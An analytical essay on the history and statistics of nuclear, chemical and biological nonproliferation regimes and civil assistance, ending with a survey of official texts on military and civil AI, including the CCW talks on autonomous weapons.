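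A single supplier could not punish a customer that could buy elsewhere, which was a strong reason to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to promise not to use imports for any nuclear explosive, and required safeguards on the goods themselves. France refused to make supply conditional on safeguards over a buyer's whole nuclear programme. After September 1977, the group did not meet in full again until March 1991.

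Pakistan built its enrichment programme during that gap. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations, and his buyers sought ordinary industrial parts that the guidelines did not cover. Stewart found in British archives that officials detected some of this buying as early as 1976. Without a working group of suppliers, Britain had to ask other governments one at a time to stop the sales, and the resulting controls varied widely.

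### Iraq's two nuclear programmes

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so its hidden programme violated obligations that India had never accepted. Inspectors regularly checked declared material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main research centre. Some of the undeclared work took place elsewhere on the same site.

The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors far wider powers than they had under the safeguards agreement. At Tuwaitha, the first team found that bombs had hit every important building, according to an IAEA account. During the second inspection, Iraqis removed equipment despite the chief inspector's order to leave everything in place. Photographs of the equipment helped persuade the team that Iraq had been running an undeclared enrichment programme, the IAEA reported.

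Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes a letter of 7 July to the UN in which Iraq's foreign minister described what he still called a "peaceful nuclear programme". Eleven days later, the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach. In September, inspectors seized many documents. According to FAS, Iraqi officials took most of them back by force, held them for about six hours and removed some. The remaining documents still exposed much of the programme.

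Civil cooperation had given Iraq trained scientists, a research centre and a respectable reason to buy equipment. France and the Soviet Union had also supplied highly enriched uranium as fuel for research reactors. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to use this safeguarded fuel for a bomb, but the war stopped the work before it was finished. The IAEA learned more about the plan only in August 1995, after General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The plan shows how a state could honour its safeguards agreement for years and still have material for a bomb when it decided to break the agreement.

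#### Reforms after 1991

The rules gave the IAEA more power than it used. The negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to what a state reported. The agency could also ask for a special inspection at an undeclared site. Kelley, who took part in the Iraqi inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has hardly ever used this right because a demand could cause a diplomatic crisis. Kelley thinks the agency has in practice forfeited the right as a result.

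The discoveries in Iraq prompted the IAEA to check whether declarations were complete and to draw up the Additional Protocol. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of discussions from the American national laboratory PNNL, treats Iraq, South Africa and North Korea as formative for these changes. One speaker said that after Iraq, reform made sense only if it gave assurance about undeclared work at places the agency already knew. Mayhew (2023) likewise describes much of the history of safeguards as a reaction to events.

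Exporters changed their rules too. According to the suppliers' own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000), Iraq had bought many dual-use goods that were not on the group's list and used them to make equipment that was on it. The suppliers adopted a second list for dual-use goods in 1992, along with the rule on comprehensive safeguards, and began telling each other about refused sales.

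Officials had known about the problem since the 1970s, so Iraq only partly explains this reform. Stewart quotes the chairman of the working group that drafted the dual-use controls, who said the Gulf War supplied the support needed for early agreement. France's decision to join the NPT also mattered because it removed the main objection to requiring comprehensive safeguards.

#### Pesticides and hospital supplies

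Western companies helped Iraq build factories that it described as pesticide plants but used to make mustard gas and nerve agents. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

The CWC did not yet exist when Iraq attacked Iranian soldiers with chemical weapons. Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, so its attacks violated that treaty but its purchases and factories did not. UN specialists confirmed the use of chemical weapons in March 1984, the year before the Australia Group first met.

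Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. During the 1980s Iraqi institutions ordered cultures of anthrax and other bacteria from an American collection that serves researchers, and US officials licensed the exports. In 1988 Iraq also imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. It said the medium was for hospitals, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year.

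UN inspectors pursued that discrepancy until Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had made biological agents. After Kamel defected the next month, Iraq also admitted putting them into weapons. Quantity can therefore be useful evidence in biology when a programme is large and inspectors can compare purchases with civil needs. The BWC gave nobody the authority to make that comparison, and the inspectors in Iraq had it because Iraq had lost a war.

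### North Korea joins and leaves

North Korea received a small research reactor from the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and its scientists trained at Soviet institutes. It built another reactor itself, using published information about a British design, and that reactor later made its plutonium. Export controls could have done little to keep this information from North Korea because it was already public.

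North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, apparently because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of selling it power reactors. This is one of the better examples of a state joining in return for civil technology, but membership did little to restrain North Korea. The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors, and North Korea put off its safeguards agreement until 1992, although the treaty allowed only 18 months.

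Soon after inspections began, samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites. In February 1993 the IAEA's board called for a special inspection of the sites. North Korea refused and on 12 March announced that it would leave the NPT. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before its three months' notice ended.

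Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea would receive two new power reactors, and fuel oil until they were ready, if it froze its existing plants. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, so the agreement did achieve some restraint. However, construction of the new reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

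Other NPT members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Security Council Resolution 1887 (2009) affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand their goods back from a state that leaves, although they cannot take back training. That right might deter a country that depends on imported reactors, but it would have made little difference to North Korea, which had built its most important plants at home.

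### Soviet weapons work in civil institutes

In the 1970s, around the time it ratified the BWC, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civil organisation that ran pharmaceutical and research institutes. Its staff did real work on vaccines and medicines, which helped to explain why it had the buildings, equipment and dangerous microbes. Former officials have estimated that the whole programme involved tens of thousands of people.

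The civil side of the Soviet programme mainly provided cover. Soviet work on biological weapons dated from the 1920s, and the country had its own scientists and factories, so it did not need foreign help under Article X to begin. Nor did it need to exploit any ambiguity in the treaty, since Article I plainly forbade making anthrax for weapons and Article II required members to destroy existing stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes.

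In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists accepted this explanation. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980, but the Soviet Union could veto any inquiry by the Security Council.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four of the institutes. The visitors saw equipment that vaccine work could not easily explain, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The visits alone had raised suspicion but produced no proof, which supports the later American argument that inspectors could miss a biological weapons programme. Even so, the team learned much more than it would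 have without the visits.

BWC members responded more weakly than the nuclear inspectors and suppliers had. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checked the reports, and the Soviet reports left out the weapons programme. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia arranged reciprocal visits, which stopped within a few years. The talks on a protocol aimed to add inspections for all members.

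### Countries with the means but no bomb

Japan has made fuller use of Article IV than almost any other country without nuclear weapons. It enriches uranium and has built reprocessing plants, and in recent years it has owned around 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, mostly stored in Britain and France. The roughly nine tonnes in Japan alone equal more than a thousand of the IAEA's significant quantities. The agency has nevertheless found no diversion to weapons.

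A government with civil nuclear technology does not automatically build a bomb. Japan's restraint has several plausible causes, including American protection, public memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and dependence on foreign uranium. Secret studies in the late 1960s concluded that nuclear weapons would isolate the country and do little for its security. Japan could still build a weapon fairly quickly if it changed its mind, which a sceptic could call hedging. But the ability to build a weapon, kept under inspection, is much less dangerous than an arsenal, and Japan has remained in that position for decades.

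Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor of the same basic design as the one it supplied to India. Taiwan also began secret weapons work, but it relied on the United States for its security and much of its nuclear fuel. Washington forced it to stop in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist revealed the programme to American intelligence. The reactor closed that year. The main difference from India was that Taiwan's suppliers had more leverage over it and were more willing to use it.

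#### Brazil, Argentina and South Africa

Brazil bought nuclear technology from West Germany under safeguards in the 1970s, while its armed forces ran a parallel programme without safeguards. Some engineers with civil training moved between the two programmes. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium, though historians doubt that its government ever decided to build a bomb.

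The presidents of Argentina and Brazil visited each other's sensitive nuclear plants in the late 1980s, and in 1990 Brazil's Fernando Collor publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. In 1991 the two countries founded a joint agency to inspect each other and accepted comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Both gave up the weapons option but kept enrichment, which suggests that protecting civil work can make restraint easier to accept. But they took these steps before either had joined the NPT, after civilian governments had replaced military ones and their rivalry had eased.

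South Africa went much further, building nuclear weapons through a programme that began as research on peaceful explosives. The United States had supplied a research reactor and trained South African scientists, but the uranium for the weapons came from a plant that South Africa had built outside safeguards. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert. International pressure made South Africa abandon the site, but it continued to build weapons.

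According to Kelley, the programme produced seven nuclear devices, which South Africa had secretly dismantled by 1991. By other accounts, it had finished six weapons and left a seventh unfinished. South Africa's security had improved with the end of the Cold War and of its war in Angola, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. It had already destroyed most of the weapons' components and records, so the inspectors checking its account had to rely heavily on cooperation from South African staff. The inspectors accepted the account, and South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium under safeguards.

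### Which safeguard failed

The cases differ in the law that applied and in how much civil access helped:

| Programme | Ban in force for the state | International checks at the time | Main civil contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, before 1974 | None on nuclear explosives | Minimal checks at CIRUS | Reactor, heavy water and training |
| Iraq, nuclear | NPT | Declared material only | Training, reactor fuel and cover for purchases |
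| Iraq, chemical | Ban on use only | None | Ingredients and factory equipment |
| Iraq, biological | BWC signed, not ratified | None | Cultures and growth medium |
| North Korea | NPT from 1985 | Limited until 1992 | Training and a small reactor |
| Soviet Union, biological | BWC from 1975 | None | Cover |
| South Africa | None until 1991 | Imported facilities only | Training and a research reactor |

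SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* describes the known cases of states diverting civil nuclear supplies as failures of export control. That description fits Iraq's purchases of dual-use equipment. It fits CIRUS less well, because Canada deliberately gave the reactor without enforceable conditions. The problem in North Korea in 1993 was enforcement, since inspectors had caught the false declaration but the Security Council did not compel access. The Soviet programme depended on secrecy and the absence of inspectors.

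The guarantee is harder to blame for what happened. Canada made its gift to India twelve years before the NPT existed, although the same belief that civil technology would encourage peaceful behaviour later shaped Article IV. Iraq's nuclear programme is stronger evidence against the guarantee, because the NPT allowed Iraq to hold highly enriched fuel for research and Iraq tried to use it for a weapon. A narrower guarantee could have protected research reactors while requiring them to run on less enriched uranium. Suppliers have since helped many countries convert their reactors to such fuel without removing anyone's right to nuclear research.

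Even when a particular device depended on civil help, the country might have built a weapon without it. India had capable engineers and later built a larger research reactor of its own. Without CIRUS, India would probably have tested later, but no one can say by how many years.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Historians know about India, Iraq and North Korea because something went wrong, so counting such cases cannot show how often civil help leads to weapons. Suppose 100 countries receive research reactors and five later start weapons programmes. The rate is 5 per cent, but in a book about only those five, civil help would precede every weapons programme. If five of 100 similar countries without reactors also started weapons programmes, the reactors would not have changed the rate, even if they had sped up some of the work.

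Adding Japan and South Africa corrects the picture only a little, because they are also selected cases. A fair count would include the many countries that received a reactor or a radiotherapy machine and never interested historians of weapons. It would also need a rule for doubtful cases such as Argentina and an allowance for undiscovered programmes.

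## Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Several political scientists have studied whether peaceful nuclear help raises the chance that a recipient will start a weapons programme or complete a bomb. They compare many states over several decades, counting each country in each year, including the great majority of years in which neither happened. Their conclusions range from almost all civil help being dangerous to nuclear power having no clear effect.

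These studies usually count by country-year, so Canada in 1960 is one row in the table and Canada in 1961 is another. Each row records what nuclear help the country had, whether it began to seek nuclear weapons, and other facts such as its income and alliances. Very few rows record the start of a weapons programme, so one doubtful case can change a result. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses about 6,200 country-years from 1954 to 2000, in which only about 15 weapons programmes began.

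### Yearly risk and risk over 30 years

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year to a country that has not yet experienced it. Even a low hazard adds up. If the yearly hazard h stays constant, the chance of at least one event in n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n

Suppose a country has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of starting a weapons programme. Its chance of going 30 years without starting one is 0.995 to the power of 30, or about 86 per cent, so its 30-year risk is about 14 per cent. If peaceful nuclear assistance doubles the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the 30-year risk rises to about 26 per cent.

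Among 100 such countries, help would lead to 12 more weapons programmes, which is serious for a supplier, but 74 of the 100 recipients would never start one. A critic of nuclear exports could correctly say that help doubles the yearly risk, and an exporter could correctly reply that about three-quarters of recipients never try to build a bomb.

Of the 17 programmes that Miller counts since 1954, only seven produced a weapon. At that rate, the 26 programmes in the example would lead to about 11 nuclear-armed states.

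### Why recipients differ from other countries

A selection effect is a difference between two groups that comes from how countries got into them. Suppose that 50 of 100 countries have a dangerous neighbour. Whether or not they receive nuclear aid, 30 per cent of the threatened countries and 10 per cent of the safe ones will seek a bomb. Threatened countries are also keener to get aid, and 40 of them receive it, compared with 10 of the safe ones.

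In this example, 13 of the 50 aided countries seek a bomb (12 threatened and one safe), while 7 of the 50 unaided countries do. Those shares, 26 and 14 per cent, are the same as in the example where aid doubled the yearly hazard, although here aid had no effect.

Researchers deal with this problem by adding control variables, which are other facts about each country that might explain the result. If they recorded the threat and compared threatened countries only with each other, they would find the same 30 per cent among those with and without aid. But they can control only for differences that someone has measured, and no dataset records a leader's private wish for a bomb.

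Suppliers also choose which countries to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers favoured their allies, the enemies of their enemies, and democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has a security reason to want a bomb, whereas an ally may already have the supplier's protection. Selection can therefore make nuclear assistance look either more or less dangerous than it is.

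Controlling for too many variables can also mislead. If a reactor leads a country to train engineers, and those engineers make a bomb possible, then controlling for the number of engineers leaves out part of the reactor's effect. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias.

### Civil agreements and sensitive technology

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used the same kind of agreement data and found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a weapon, especially if they also faced security threats. The same was true of help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. Fuhrmann argues that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and that major suppliers should reconsider how much they give.

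Miller describes two ways in which civil work could lead to weapons, as part of the conventional view that he goes on to question. Civil work trains scientists, which lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme, and it can strengthen a nuclear bureaucracy that later presses for a bomb to increase its budget or prestige. A government would be most tempted by a cheaper programme in a crisis, which fits the stronger effect among threatened countries. But selection would also produce this pattern, because a threatened government has more reason to seek civil agreements as a first step towards a bomb.

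Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower kind of help, which he calls sensitive assistance. This means helping a state design or build a weapon, supplying it with a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Research reactors, power reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges do not count. He required at least two sources for each case and found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000.

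Kroenig studied whether countries acquire nuclear weapons, not whether they start a programme. He used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor multiplies the yearly chance, or hazard, of acquisition. His controls included income, industrial capacity, military rivalry, alliance with a nuclear power, type of government and openness to trade. After these controls, sensitive assistance raised the hazard by 711 per cent, to about eight times the level without it. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent.

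Both figures are very uncertain. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 28 times the original hazard for the main estimate, and about 1.1 to 17 times for countries with a weapons programme. The data are fairly good evidence that sensitive help matters, but give little indication of how much.

#### Twelve recipients, three arsenals

Three of Kroenig's 12 recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested its first device in 2006. The other eight, which include Japan, Brazil, Egypt and Algeria, have none. Assistance could still have had a large relative effect, because the starting risk is so small. If a country's yearly chance of acquiring a weapon is 0.1 per cent, multiplying it by eight raises the 30-year risk from about 3 per cent to about 21 per cent, so nearly four in five recipients would still have no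 weapon.

The small number of cases also makes the result fragile. Kroenig could remove any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data without changing his finding, but when he removed any two, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. He does not find this surprising, since only one recipient with a weapon would then remain. Still, a general claim about sensitive help depends on the histories of three countries.

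Countries that received sensitive assistance differed from other countries even before they received it. About three-quarters of the country-years with assistance belonged to industrialised countries, compared with less than a quarter of the other country-years, and there was a similar gap in military rivalries. Kroenig therefore repeated the analysis with matching, which pairs each recipient with the most similar non-recipient available. This nearly eliminated the gaps. The estimated effect rose to about 13 times the original hazard, but the confidence interval widened to between about 1.7 and 96 times.

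Matching cannot correct for a supplier's motives. Kroenig notes that suppliers often gave sensitive help cheaply or free because they wanted the recipient to have the technology for strategic reasons. The Soviet Union, for instance, wanted to strengthen China's defences against the United States. A recipient chosen for that reason was probably more likely to want a bomb than a country with the same income and rivalries that no supplier had chosen.

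Much of this assistance was not peaceful either. France gave Israel a weapon design, and China gave one to Pakistan. Article IV of the NPT covers only peaceful use, so these transfers are poor evidence about the treaty's promise of exchange. Japan bought reprocessing technology from France, which is much closer to what that promise covers, and has not built nuclear weapons.

#### The exchange of 2010

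A year after publishing Fuhrmann's article, the journal *International Security* published *Correspondence* (2010), in which Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor criticized his claims and Fuhrmann replied.

Kroenig had already published a result that conflicts with Fuhrmann's. In a check on his main findings, he added a variable for whether a country had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor. Its coefficient was negative in every model and statistically significant in some, which, taken at face value, means that countries with that help were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, with countries giving up the bomb in return for help with research and energy.

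The studies conflict partly because they hold different things constant. Suppose a country receives a reactor and, ten years later, a reprocessing plant. Kroenig's model attributes any extra risk to the plant and estimates what the reactor adds by itself. A study that counts civil agreements can attribute the same risk to cooperation as a whole. Kroenig's approach is better for deciding which exports to refuse. But if selling the reactor made it harder to refuse the plant later, his approach leaves out part of the reactor's effect.

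A negative result for reactors makes it hard to argue that all civil help is dangerous in the same way, but it doesn't prove that the bargain works. Suppliers may have sold reactors to countries they already trusted, and a country with a powerful ally had less need for a bomb whether or not it bought a reactor.

### Technical cooperation through the IAEA

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested whether the IAEA's aid has the same effect as help from individual countries. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), which covers the years since 1972, reports that countries receiving technical cooperation on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes mining uranium, making reactor fuel and handling it, so this aid is closer to bomb-making than the agency's work on cancer or tsetse flies.

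This finding is evidence against the common assumption that aid is safe if it goes through an international agency that also runs inspections. But the selection problem is worst here, because governments propose their own projects. A government considering a weapon has good reason to request fuel-cycle training, and would then appear in the data as a country that received aid and later sought a bomb. Even if the association is causal, it concerns a small part of the programme and is no reason to cut the rest.

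### Power reactors

Miller tested a different belief, that building nuclear power stations leads countries towards the bomb. He defined an energy programme as at least one power reactor in operation or under construction, excluding research reactors. He then looked at whether the country started a weapons programme the following year, which makes it less likely that he treated a reactor built for an existing weapons programme as the cause of that programme.

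The raw results depend on the definition:

| Country's power reactors | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |
| None operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| At least one operating | 0.17% | 592 |

On the wider definition, countries with energy programmes were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme as countries without them. At those rates, the risk over 30 years would be about 14 per cent with an energy programme and 6 per cent without one. On the narrower definition, countries with energy programmes were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. Both comparisons involve very few countries. The 0.51 per cent represents four, and the 0.17 per cent represents only Argentina, which is a doubtful case.

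Miller then fitted nine statistical models, using three measures of energy programmes with three sets of controls. Seven gave a negative coefficient, meaning a lower risk with an energy programme, and none was statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. For the wider definition, controlling for income and industry reduced the odds ratio to 1.4, meaning that the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year were 40 per cent higher with an energy programme. Industrial capacity had an odds ratio of 7.24 in the same model, which suggests that much of the raw difference arose because industrialised countries are more likely both to build reactors and to seek weapons.

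These estimates are sensitive to whether Iran is included. Miller considers Iran a questionable case because construction of the Bushehr reactor had stopped when the country began its weapons programme. Before he added economic controls, the effect for the wider definition was close to statistical significance with Iran included and far from it with Iran excluded.

Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, so they could miss a real effect. He argues that this would be more worrying if his estimates had been large, positive and uncertain, whereas most were small and negative. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nuclear power strongly promotes weapons, but it does not rule out a modest increase. If the true odds ratio were 1.4, the effect might matter to a supplier of reactors to dozens of countries.

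Among countries that sought weapons, an energy programme gave little clear advantage. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is among the eight because it never completed a power reactor. Moving it to the other group changes the success rates to 50 per cent with an energy programme and 29 per cent without. However, two other datasets, which date weapons programmes differently, show no consistent advantage for either group.

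#### Scrutiny and dependence

Power reactors make a country more capable of building a bomb, but Miller proposes two restraints that could explain why their overall effect is weak. Reactors draw scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and they leave a country dependent on imported fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off.

To test the first idea, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programmes in 15 countries. When the country had an energy programme, the United States underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments and overestimated it in 48 per cent. When the country had no energy programme, it underestimated in 52 per cent and overestimated in 15 per cent. American analysts were therefore much more alarmed by countries with energy programmes, but hardly more accurate about them. Governments also choose which assessments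 to declassify, and may keep embarrassing ones secret.

Countries that sought weapons also faced American sanctions more often if they had a nuclear energy programme, in 29 per cent of the years they sought weapons compared with 9 per cent for countries without one. Taiwanese officials concluded in 1977 that they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity. Sweden had planned its energy programme partly as a route to the bomb, but came to depend on American technology and fuel, which made weapons harder to pursue.

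Miller calls these easy cases for his argument, because Taiwan and Sweden were allied to or friendly with the United States. The restraint comes from the supplier's leverage, so it should be weaker where a country makes its own fuel or can turn to a supplier that imposes fewer conditions, as India did after 1974.

### Membership of the NPT

Studies of NPT membership have the selection problem in reverse. Governments that do not want nuclear weapons are the most willing to sign a treaty against them, so members would seek weapons less often even if the treaty had no effect. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out largely to keep the option of building them, so the high share of nuclear-armed states among the few non-members is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks.

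Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from the preferences of the countries that joined it. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they used each state's record with other treaties to estimate how willing it was to bind itself, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Ratifying the NPT was still associated with a lower likelihood of seeking nuclear weapons. The method improves on a simple comparison, but a state's general willingness to join treaties is only a rough guide to whether it wants a bomb.

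Bressler (2021), in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, describes two reasons Fuhrmann and Lupu give for why the treaty might work. The treaty reduces uncertainty about what other countries are doing, which makes the consequences of cheating worse, and domestic politics can help hold a government to its promise. Bressler also observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea complicates this point because it separated plutonium as a member and tested a device three years after announcing its withdrawal.

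*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a post from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the results of 13 quantitative studies as varied. Its subtitle raises the possibility that the treaty's effect is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the available data could never separate it from other causes. Almost every country has joined, so few non-members remain for comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union also pressed their allies directly while promoting the treaty, so a fall in weapons programmes could reflect either the treaty or that pressure.

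Even if the effect of membership were well established, researchers could infer little from it about the peaceful-use guarantee. A country that joins accepts a ban and inspections at the same time as it receives a promise of exchange, so researchers cannot use a single membership variable to tell which of the three restrained it.

### Why the results conflict

The five studies differ in what they measure as much as in what they found:

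| Study | Help or commitment | Years | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil cooperation agreements | 1950–2000 | Starting a programme, acquiring a weapon | Higher risk, especially under threat |
| Kroenig | Sensitive assistance | 1945–2000 | Acquiring a weapon | 8 times the hazard (95% interval about 2 to 28) |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA aid on the fuel cycle | From 1972 | Seeking a weapon | Higher risk |
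| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction | 1954–2000 | Starting a programme | 1.4 times the odds, not distinguishable from no effect |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu | NPT membership | From 1970 | Seeking a weapon | Lower risk |

The clearest example of the problem is that Fuhrmann studies agreements while Miller studies reactors. More than 20 countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all sought nuclear weapons according to Miller's coding. A study of agreements can count these five as countries that received help and later wanted a bomb, if the agreement came first. Miller's study counts them as countries that wanted a bomb without having an energy programme. Only about 15 programmes began in the whole period, so the way five countries are classified can easily reverse a result.

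Both measures are valid. An agreement is a better sign of early cooperation, including training and research reactors, but it may never produce anything. A power reactor is a real, expensive object, but counting only power reactors excludes research reactors such as India's CIRUS. Miller's findings are more relevant to someone deciding whether to sell a power station, and Fuhrmann's warning to someone planning a training programme or a research reactor.

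The evidence is strongest for the danger of sensitive technology, despite Kroenig's wide confidence intervals, because bomb material is the hardest part of a weapon to obtain. The evidence that ordinary civil help causes weapons programmes is weaker and depends more on definitions. The evidence that such help prevents them is also weaker, because Kroenig's negative result for reactors came from a secondary check and could reflect which customers suppliers chose.

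### The difficulty of repeating this for other weapons

Nuclear programmes suit statistical research because they leave dated evidence. Governments publish cooperation agreements, reactors take years to build, and other countries can detect a test. Researchers still disagree about when some programmes began, but they can usually agree on which countries eventually got the bomb.

A similar study of chemical weapons would need to measure peaceful help, most of which is ordinary trade between companies. Almost every country with a chemical industry has imported equipment, ingredients or training, so there would be few unaided countries for comparison. Researchers would also find it harder to tell which countries had made weapons. Iraq's nerve agent factories looked like pesticide plants, and a government can make a useful quantity of mustard gas without any event as visible as a nuclear test.

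Both assistance and weapons programmes are harder to measure in biology. Scientists exchange cultures, methods and students all the time, and even a very large weapons programme can stay hidden, as the Soviet one did. A dataset compiled in 1985 might have recorded the Soviet Union as a compliant member of the BWC. Such errors would be systematic, because a country with a good civil industry can hide a weapons programme more easily.

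Asking whether assistance leads to acquisition makes little sense for most weapons under the CCW, because many armies already had mines and incendiary weapons when the restrictions came into force. The convention's exchange clauses concern clearance, so a useful study would compare land cleared or casualties in countries that received different amounts of help. That study would also have a selection problem, because donors send the most help to the countries with the most mines.

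## Official texts on AI that address restraint and access

Governments have adopted some texts that restrain military AI and others that promise wider access to civil AI. No binding treaty links restraint to access as the NPT, BWC and CWC do, though a few weaker texts contain some of each. The nearest thing to an official bargain was a US regulation on chip exports, which the government withdrew before companies had to comply.

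| Text | Force | Restraint | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | Not binding | Law of war applies; consider proliferation risks | Measures should not hamper peaceful uses |
| American chip export controls (from 2022) | Binding on exporters | Licences for advanced chips | None |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI (March 2024) | Not binding | No use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Help for developing countries to gain access |
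| UN resolution on AI capacity-building (July 2024) | Not binding | Very little | Training, cooperation, non-discriminatory business conditions |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Binding on states that ratify | Protection of human rights; national defence excluded | Most research exempt; exchange of information |
| American "diffusion" rule on chips (January 2025, withdrawn in May) | Binding on exporters | Quotas and security conditions | Larger quotas for governments that accept conditions |
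| Chinese action plan (July 2025) | Not binding | Risk assessment and testing | Shared infrastructure, open-source models, training |
| UN resolution on an AI dialogue (August 2025) | Sets up meetings only | None | Discussion of gaps in capacity |
| CCW experts' report on autonomous weapons (September 2026) | Not binding | Limits on use; human judgement and control | Probably none |
| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | Political agreement | A channel for AI incidents | None announced |

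### Autonomous weapons and the lost clause

In the CCW talks, an autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Experts met to discuss such weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the 2016 review conference set up a standing group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles.

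One of those principles is that measures under the CCW "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". Another is that states that develop or buy autonomous weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring them. One official text on AI therefore addresses both restraint and access, although neither principle obliges anyone to act.

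The principle on peaceful uses is wider than the NPT's rule against hampering, which applies only to safeguards. A government could cite the principle against a proposal to stop exports of navigation software for delivery drones, but could not use it to obtain the software, because the 2019 text imposes no duty to facilitate exchange.

The clause no longer appears in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December 2025 by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and require enough human judgement and control to keep attacks lawful. Under the draft, states should limit the weapons' targets, area and duration of operation, and make sure that someone can deactivate them in time. The only exchange it provides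 for is voluntary sharing of practices for reviewing whether a new weapon is legal, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus at a meeting on 4 September 2026 that ran past midnight. The report probably has no peaceful-use clause either. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, outlined it to the committee preparing the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, shows that he listed a description of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations, human control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility, but not peaceful uses.

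On the last day, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that nothing in the report should affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities", according to the United Nations transcript. The statement also suggests that Türkiye had not found such protection in the text, since it would otherwise have had less reason to make it. The delegate added that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Freedom to do civil research with no duty to share would suit a country with its own drone industry better than one hoping to acquire the technology.

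### How the experts dropped manufacture and transfer

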